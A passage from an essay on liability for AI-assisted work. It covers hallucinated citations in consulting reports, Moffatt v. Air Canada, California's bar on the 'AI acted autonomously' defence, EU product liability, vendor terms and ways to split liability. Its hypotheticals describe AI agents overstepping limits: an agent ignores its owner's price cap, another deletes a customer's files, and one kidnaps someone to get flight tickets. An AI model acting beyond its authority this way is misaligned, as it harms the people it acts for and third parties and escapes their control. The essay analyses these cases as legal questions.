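For much of 2026, contributors also had to mark AI-assisted patches with an "Assisted-by" tag. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that about 10% of the 18,533 changes in one version had the tag, although developers believed AI use was much more common. Many contributors didn't know about it, and others left it out on purpose. Torvalds, who created Linux, argued that what matters is whether developers understand their code, whatever tools they use. The documentation has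 since dropped the tag, but contributors should still describe their tools when they submit a patch.

LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a critical blog post, predicts that when serious defects appear, people will struggle to tell whether AI wrote the faulty code. That would be a loss, because we can't calculate errors per AI-assisted patch without knowing which patches those are. But a tag that most people left out wouldn't have given us a reliable figure either.

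"Full responsibility" for a patch rarely includes paying for the damage. The kernel's licence excludes liability for defects as far as the law allows, so a company whose servers crash can't normally recover its losses from the contributor. In practice, the contributor has to answer questions, help fix the bug and win back the maintainers' trust. This probably works quite well for people who submit patches every week, but it means much less to somebody who sends one patch and disappears.

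### A consultant's refund

Consulting firms sell reports under the firm's name, so the client usually deals with a company rather than an individual signer. The client also has a contract and can withhold payment or ask for a refund.

In June 2026, a report by KPMG, one of the four largest accounting and consulting firms, turned out to contain hallucinations. Deloitte, another of the four, had earlier agreed to refund a client part of its fee for a report with similar errors. The government paid Deloitte's Australian firm about A$440,000 for a review, delivered in 2025, of the computer system that penalises welfare recipients. Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that the review cited a book he had never heard of by a scholar whose work he knew. It also cited other nonexistent works and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected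 version that disclosed its use of an AI model, and agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee.

The refund compensated the client, whereas the $2,500 fine in *Fletcher* didn't compensate the opposing side. But the refund covered only part of the price, and a fee is a poor measure of the harm a bad report can do. Repaying it wouldn't help people if a department had cut off their benefits because of an invented finding. The Australian department said the corrections left the recommendations unchanged, so the damage in this case may have been small.

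Rudge had no stake in the contract, and he found the errors only because the government had published the report. Many consulting reports stay private, and their readers are often the managers who commissioned them. A manager who has already acted on a report may not want to find out that it is wrong.

### Full blame and partial credit

Porsdam Mann and co-authors argue in *Generative AI entails a credit–blame asymmetry* (2023) that people who answer for an AI's mistakes may deserve less credit when it does well. We usually praise people for work that took skill or effort, so a user deserves less praise if the AI supplied most of the skill. Blame doesn't depend on effort in the same way. Someone who publishes a false claim without checking it is careless, even if producing it took her only one prompt.

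I think it can be fair to blame someone for work they adopted without crediting them for producing it. If you bring a shop-bought cake to dinner, you don't deserve praise for baking it, but you do deserve blame for not reading the label if you knew a guest was allergic to nuts. Likewise, a lawyer who looks up thirty AI-supplied citations deserves credit for checking them, but not for finding the cases.

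The asymmetry becomes unfair if people blame her for an error that careful checking couldn't have caught. It can also be unfair when somebody else benefits. A lawyer with her own practice keeps the time her agent saves, and may value it more than praise. But the manager who signs for 1,000 contract dates is responsible for the errors while her employer keeps the savings.

Hallucinated references distort credit in another way. Zhao and colleagues found that the real scholars named in them had 68.8% more publications than those named in comparable genuine references, so people who were already prominent got extra credit for papers they never wrote.

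In mathematics, the dispute is mostly about credit, partly because computers can check formal proofs, which leaves fewer errors for anyone to be responsible for. Quanta Magazine described three positions in November 2026. The Leiden Declaration, a statement by mathematicians, reserves credit for humans. OpenAI signs papers as a company, and Anthropic lists its model Claude as the author.

Reserving credit for humans keeps a responsible person on the paper, but it could credit somebody who did little more than pose the problem. A company can publish corrections and pay compensation, so OpenAI's signature meets part of COPE's objection to AI authors, though readers can't tell from it which people did the work. Listing Claude may show more accurately where a proof came from. But if COPE is right, Claude can't answer for the paper, and someone at Anthropic still has to.

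Much of this disagreement comes from using one list of names to assign both credit and responsibility. A paper could state who or what produced each part of the proof, and separately name the people who will answer for it. Medical journals already do something close to this by requiring authors to disclose an AI's work but not list the AI as an author. This wouldn't settle who deserves a prize, but readers would know who has to correct a mistake, regardless of who claims credit.

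### Someone has to look

It's too early to know whether harsher penalties help in science. The audit's data end in August 2025, before arXiv announced its ban, so repeating the audit with papers from 2027 would be the obvious test.

The chance of detection seems to matter a great deal. Journal reviewers are experts, but they let most fake references through, probably because they read a paper for its ideas and rarely look up its references. ACL found more than 100 affected papers by systematically searching for every reference. A quick automatic search followed by a human check seems to work better than expertise for finding nonexistent sources.

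An opponent matters more when the cited source is real but doesn't support the claim, because someone needs a reason to read it. Opposing lawyers can win a motion by finding such an error, while a peer reviewer gains almost nothing. Zhao and colleagues suspect that court filings contain more hallucinations than scientific writing, because filings lack comparable means of verification. That seems doubtful for US courts, which have good databases and opposing lawyers, but nobody has measured the rate in filings.

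Software has the best automatic tests, and users often find the errors those tests miss. Consulting seems to have the weakest checks, since many reports have no opponent and no outside readers. A client could partly fix this with little effort by searching for a report's references before paying the final instalment.

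## Should the deploying company or the AI developer share the liability?

The full-responsibility rule works only if somebody has adopted the AI's work. But an AI agent can act outside any permission its user gave, and the user may disown the act as soon as she hears of it, having neither ratified it nor signed off on it. The law must then determine whether the person who suffered the loss can recover it from anyone.

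Besides the user, the deployer and the developer might have to pay. The deployer puts an AI system to use, as an airline does with a chatbot on its website, and the developer builds the system. A lawyer who works alone with an AI agent is both user and deployer. When a manager approves an agent's list at work, her employer is the deployer.

### Contracts that nobody reviewed

Software was placing and accepting orders long before AI agents existed. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute from 1999, deals with contracts made this way. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*, 49 of the 50 US states have adopted it. Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* identifies New York as the exception.

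The act calls such software an "electronic agent", although it isn't an agent in the legal sense. Under the Illinois General Assembly's version, *Automated transaction*, two parties' electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. E-SIGN, a law the U.S. Congress passed in 2000, similarly prevents a court from rejecting a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to make it. This protection applies only if the software's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound".

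Suppose the bicycle shop's purchasing agent orders 1,000 inner tubes at $6 each overnight, and the supplier's software accepts the order. The contract isn't invalid just because both owners were asleep. But these provisions don't settle whether the order counts as the shop owner's when she had set a limit of $4 each.

The Model Law on Automated Contracting, which the UN's trade law commission adopted in 2024, is more explicit (UNCITRAL, 2025). Unless the parties have agreed on another procedure, article 7 attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system to take that action. The accompanying guide for lawmakers suggests identifying that person by asking who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The person doesn't have to know about each step, and an unexpected result alone doesn't prevent attribution.

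So the order is attributed to the shop owner, but the guide separates attribution from liability. Ordinary contract law on mistakes still applies, and the owner keeps any claim she has against the company that provided the software.

An optional provision, article 8, would protect her further. The supplier couldn't rely on the order if she couldn't reasonably have expected it and the supplier knew, or should have known, that she didn't expect it. She had told the supplier in writing that orders above $5,000 needed her approval, so a $6,000 order should have made the supplier suspicious. It's less clear whether she could reasonably have expected the order, since people who use AI agents know that the agents sometimes ignore limits.

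The model law binds nobody until a country enacts it. In August 2025 the European Commission was considering whether to bring it into EU law or rely on recommendations and voluntary contract terms, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission seeks to address legal uncertainty of AI-driven automated contracts*. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a later draft of such terms, which the European Law Institute has not yet approved.

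### A chatbot's advice about a funeral fare

The best-known decision against a deployer concerns a false statement rather than an order. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claim before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket, but it linked to a page on the airline's website that ruled this out. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied in time, but the airline refused the reduction.

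Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission" because it amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity. The phrase "separate legal entity" is Rivers's paraphrase, though people often attribute it to the airline. Rivers held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot.

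The ruling was based on negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving false information to someone who reasonably relies on it and is harmed as a result. Rivers found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the website against another. A lawyer who files an unchecked brief can't argue that she had no reason to check it, because she has a duty to do so. Air Canada had to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

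Lawmakers and lawyers often cite *Moffatt*, but it carries little legal weight. In a message to other legal scholars titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot, so the tribunal did not have to consider what testing would have counted as reasonable care. It also did not consider whether the chatbot's developer should pay part of the damages.

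### California bars one excuse

A California statute now bars the kind of argument that Rivers rejected. Under Civil Code section 1714.46, in effect since January 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system can't defend itself by claiming that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The bill, AB 316, passed its final vote in the state Assembly 78 to 0 and became law in October 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025).

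This is a limited change. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis for legislators, found no example of a defendant who had won with this defence. A plaintiff must still prove every element of her claim, such as carelessness and a resulting loss. Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, worried that courts would read the bill as banning all evidence about how an AI system behaved. The California Legislature's *AB 316* (2025) records that the Senate then amended the bill to clarify which defences and evidence remain.

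If a company's AI agent deletes a customer's files, the company can't defend itself by arguing that the agent acted on its own. It can still argue that a failed disk had already destroyed the files, that no sensible company could have foreseen the deletion, or that the developer shipped a faulty update. A court can take the developer's share of the fault into account, but it can't assign a share to the AI, because the statute mentions only the fault of another "person or entity".

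The foreseeability argument could partly restore the defense that the statute removed, because a company that says nobody could have predicted what the agent would do comes close to saying that the agent acted by itself. Judges will have to decide how to distinguish the two arguments.

### Who gains and who could have prevented it

One reason to make deployers pay is that they profit from delegating. Dalley, in *A Theory of Agency Law*, argues that a principal who chooses to work through an agent must bear the foreseeable consequences because she also keeps the benefits. If she could keep the gains while strangers paid for the accidents, she would delegate too much. Dalley describes agency as a technology that lets people do more than they could alone, so her argument extends easily to software. The bicycle shop owner saves the wages of a human buyer, and so should pay for the kinds of mistake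 that such software predictably makes.

But developers profit from delegation too, through the fees they collect from every deployer, and they know more than any deployer about how the system fails. Dalley's argument could therefore support a claim against both the developer and the deployer. However, it covers only foreseeable consequences, and Kolt doubts whether this limit suits AI agents that behave very unpredictably.

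The law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin start from a different problem in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), which is that many legal rules depend on what a person knew or intended. For example, a US politician who sues for defamation has to show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the truth. If a language model falsely states that the politician committed a crime, there may be no speaker with the required state of mind.

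Ayres and Balkin would instead judge AI by objective standards. A court would ask whether the people who designed or used the system took reasonable care to reduce the risk. They add, in a passage quoted by Kolt, that nobody should get "a reduced duty of care" by replacing a human agent with an AI one. If a company would have to supervise a clerk who sends letters to customers, it must also supervise software that replaces the clerk. This approach resolves the problem of intentions, but a court would still have to decide how much care is reasonable and how to divide liability between the developer and the deployer.

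Kolt proposes dividing liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to repair it. He warns against simply applying agency law to AI. Under that law, a principal's liability for an agent's wrongs depends partly on how much control she has, so companies could reduce their liability by controlling their AI less.

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi's theory of the cheapest avoider also focuses on prevention. It holds that the law should place liability on whoever can avoid the accident at the lowest cost. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) applies this theory to AI agents and finds that the cheapest avoider is often the provider, because users may be unable to detect a defect in an agent or to fix one they find.

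Which party can most easily prevent an error depends on the error, however. A developer can reduce the number of invented cases for all its customers, but it can't know that a particular shop won't pay more than $4 for an inner tube. The shop owner could have enforced that limit in her payment system.

Hyperdimensional's *A Legal Framework for AI Agents*, an essay by a policy writer who isn't a lawyer, would hold users responsible by default, except when the AI goes far beyond its task. For example, a user who asks an agent to book a flight might not be liable if it kidnaps an airline boss's son to get the tickets. Most disputes will involve much smaller matters, such as a $6 inner tube, which the exception probably wouldn't cover.

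### A $1 million fix

Suppose 10,000 lawyers use the same AI tool and each spends $600 checking a brief for invented cases, for a total of $6 million. If the developer could prevent the same errors by spending $1 million on a better search system, fixing the tool would be cheaper.

If only users are liable, the developer doesn't pay for the errors, but it may still make the fix. The fix saves each lawyer $600, so the developer could raise its price by $200, collect $2 million and make a profit of $1 million, and each lawyer would be $400 better off. The economist Ronald Coase argued that people who can bargain easily will tend to reach the efficient result whoever is initially liable.

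This requires lawyers to know about the problem and believe the developer has solved it. If only 1,000 understand the risk and would otherwise check, they will pay at most $600,000 in total for the improvement. The other 9,000 see no reason to pay more, so the developer leaves the tool as it is.

The bargain can also fail when other people bear the losses. Suppose none of the 10,000 lawyers check their briefs, 5% of the briefs contain an invented case, and each of those 500 briefs costs the other side $3,000. The total loss is $1.5 million, or $150 per lawyer. No lawyer will spend $600 to avoid an average bill of $150, which leaves the $1 million fix as the only precaution worth its cost.

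If the lawyers had to repay the whole $1.5 million, they would pay up to that amount for a tool without the defect, and the developer would have a reason to spend $1 million fixing it. But if half of the victims never recover anything, the lawyers' bill falls to $750,000, and they won't pay enough to cover the fix. Making the developer liable would help if the victims recover nothing because the lawyers can't pay, but not if they never notice the error and so never sue.

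Desai and Riedl expect the practices of online commerce to solve many of these problems better than broad new rules would. People buy from strangers across the world because credit card companies, ratings and platform guarantees protect them. One of the authors ordered two DVDs through Amazon that never arrived. He worried that a dishonest seller had his card details, but Amazon had never passed them on. A platform for AI agents could also screen sellers or refund mistaken orders, and it would have a commercial reason to do so.

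Reputation works well for DVDs because every buyer knows whether the parcel arrived. It works less well for errors that users don't notice, like wrong dates in a list of 1,000 contracts. Still, the history of invented citations somewhat supports the optimists. Courts sanctioned the people who filed them, not the developers, yet newer models seem to invent far fewer. Developers evidently had other reasons to improve their products, including competition and bad publicity.

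### What developers owe under current law

In the European Union, the revised Product Liability Directive is due to apply to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers software, including AI systems. A person who suffers harm has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the developer was careless. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or a causal link once the person shows that it is likely. The developer can't exclude this liability by contract.

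The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data. It excludes property used only for professional purposes, and data used for professional purposes. Only individuals can claim, and financial loss alone doesn't give rise to a claim.

So under the directive, a developer may have to compensate a family if an AI agent deletes their photographs, but not a company if the agent deletes its customer database. The developer also wouldn't owe anything for the half day that an opponent wastes on an invented case, the extra $2,000 for the inner tubes, or a missed contract deadline. National contract and negligence laws might cover some of these losses, but the directive leaves out nearly everything that commonly goes wrong when people adopt AI-written text.

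A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, could have helped people claim for financial losses. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025, after concluding that agreement was unlikely. Claimants who rely on negligence must still meet each country's ordinary burden of proof.

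Courts in the United States are still working out when AI developers are liable. Frankfurt Kurnit, a law firm, describes two cases that would extend liability beyond the user. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California allowed discrimination claims to proceed against Workday, whose software screens job applicants, on the theory that Workday acted as an agent of the employers who used the software. This is compatible with the rule that software can't be a legal agent, because Workday is a company. In the other case, Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT is addictive and unreliable and lacks meaningful safeguards, especially for children.

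A product liability claim could allege that a system lacked guardrails, or that the developer failed to warn users about its errors. But American courts generally refuse to award damages for purely financial losses through product liability. Moffatt's loss was purely financial, and the Canadian tribunal could compensate him because negligent misrepresentation covers such losses. Negligent misrepresentation wouldn't help a lawyer's opponent much against the developer, because the opponent lost time checking the false citation rather than relying on it.

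Lawmakers have proposed both expanding and limiting developers' liability. The AI LEAD Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue their developers in federal court. A California bill from the same year, SB 813, would have given developers some protection. The California Senate Judiciary Committee describes it as creating a rebuttable presumption against liability for systems that a private body had certified.

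### Terms of service and insurance

For most business losses, the contract between the developer and the user matters more than any of these rules. Desai and Riedl expect AI agents to come with the usual software terms, in which the provider does not promise that the product will work perfectly. Many software contracts also cap what the provider owes at the fees for a set period. If the shop owner pays $240 a year for her purchasing agent and her contract has a one-year cap, she can recover at most $240 of her $2,000 loss, even if she proves that the developer was careless.

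Gabison and Xian explain that providers want such terms because they can't predict how customers will use an agent, and so can't estimate the risk. The same purchasing software might buy inner tubes for one customer and aircraft parts for another. A developer that accepted unlimited liability would have to charge both customers for the possibility of a disaster.

Large customers can negotiate who bears the liability, while a small shop has to take the vendor's standard terms. According to Frankfurt Kurnit, a deployer can ask for an indemnity, which is a promise to cover its losses if the agent acts without authority or malfunctions. The vendor can make human oversight a condition, and may then refuse to pay if the customer's staff approve everything without looking. Vendors sometimes accept risk when customers demand it. In 2023, several of the largest, including Microsoft and OpenAI, promised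 to defend business customers against copyright claims over AI output.

These contracts bind only the parties who agreed to them. The opponent who wasted half a day never accepted the developer's terms, so a disclaimer doesn't prevent the opponent from suing. But the law seldom gives a stranger a claim for that kind of loss.

Insurance could spread losses that nobody can prevent at a reasonable cost. In the example of 10,000 lawyers, an insurer could cover the $1.5 million by charging each lawyer about $150, plus its own costs. It would see which tools led to the most claims and could charge less to lawyers who used safer tools. That would give developers a reason to make the $1 million fix even if most lawyers knew nothing about error rates.

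Insurers need data to set such prices, and many have been cautious. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced clauses that let insurers exclude harm caused by generative AI from general business policies. Other insurers sell separate cover for AI failures. Lawyers' malpractice policies may pay for a client's loss, but they typically don't pay fines, so an insured lawyer still has a personal reason to check the AI's output.

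### The case against sharing

The strongest reason to leave all the liability with the user is that sharing it could weaken her incentive to check the agent's output. Suppose a check costs a lawyer $600, and skipping it would lead to errors for which she would pay $1,000 on average, so she should do the check. If the developer always pays half, her average cost for the errors drops to $500, and skipping the check becomes cheaper.

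A court can avoid much of this by dividing the loss according to fault. A lawyer who never opened the cases would bear most of the loss, and checking them still saves her money as long as she expects to bear more than 60% of it. She alone would also bear any suspension or loss of reputation.

Dividing losses by fault could be expensive because someone has to work out who was at fault, whereas under the full-responsibility rule the court only has to look at the signature. An invented case might come from the language model, a legal research product built on it, a faulty database or the lawyer's own instructions. Gabison and Xian point out that models can answer differently each time, so running the same request again may not reproduce the error. For a $3,000 loss, a single expert witness could cost more than the claim is worth.

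If an AI tool logged each search and source, a lawyer could quickly show whether an invented case came from the tool or from her own notes. But the developer usually controls the log and has little reason to keep one that could be used against it.

Liability would also raise prices. If the developer had to pay the whole $1.5 million, it would add about $150 to each lawyer's bill. Lawyers who check everything would pay the same as those who check nothing, because the developer can't tell them apart. That is unfair to the careful lawyers, but the higher prices aren't a new cost to society, because the lawyers' opponents already lose that $1.5 million.

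Developers might withdraw useful tools instead of charging more. In a version of this problem that Kolt describes, the law holds specialised AI agents to a higher standard than general ones, so wealthy developers could avoid building legal or medical agents and leave the work to smaller companies that produce less safe ones. Developers who give their models away have no price to raise and often don't know who uses them. The EU directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

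### Three ways to divide the bill

Under sole user liability, the person who used or signed the AI's work pays the whole loss. Under joint liability with contribution, the victim can collect the whole loss from any party at fault, and whoever pays can recover the others' shares. Suppose a court finds a lawyer 60% and a developer 40% responsible for a $3,000 loss. The victim can collect $3,000 from the developer, which can then claim $1,800 from the lawyer. If the lawyer is bankrupt, the developer bears that $1,800 instead of the victim.

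Under strict deployer liability, the company that runs the AI system pays for the harm the system causes, even if the company was careful. The company can then try to recover some of the money from the developer by contract.

| Test | Sole user liability | Joint liability with contribution | Strict deployer liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone identifiable answers | Yes for signed work, less clearly for unapproved acts | Yes, but the parties may fight over shares | Yes, if the victim can tell who runs the system |
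| That person could have prevented the error | Usually for thirty citations, rarely for an act nobody saw | Usually, since liability depends on fault | Often, through limits, staffing and choice of tool |
| Errors become rarer | Users check more, but developers feel only indirect pressure | Both have reasons to act, though each may rely on the other | Deployers supervise more and can demand better tools |
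| Victims get back what they lost | Only if the user can pay | More likely, if a developer at fault has money | Likely with a large company, unlikely with a small one |

These ratings assume that the law recognises the victim's loss. If the law allows no claim for wasted time or lost profits, changing who is liable won't compensate the victim for them.

Strict deployer liability would make the biggest difference to employees such as the manager with 1,000 contract dates. Her employer would have to consider whether the errors would cost more than giving her 40 more hours for a full check. If she alone were liable, the employer could ignore the errors, and she probably couldn't pay for them.

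For a lawyer who practises alone, deployer liability is no different from user liability, because she is both the deployer and the user. Joint liability might help her, but only if someone else was at fault. Clare, the careful lawyer whose database contained a fake case, could pass the loss on to the database company if it had been careless. If the company had also been careful, her opponent would bear the loss under a fault-based system, whereas Clare would have to pay under strict deployer liability.
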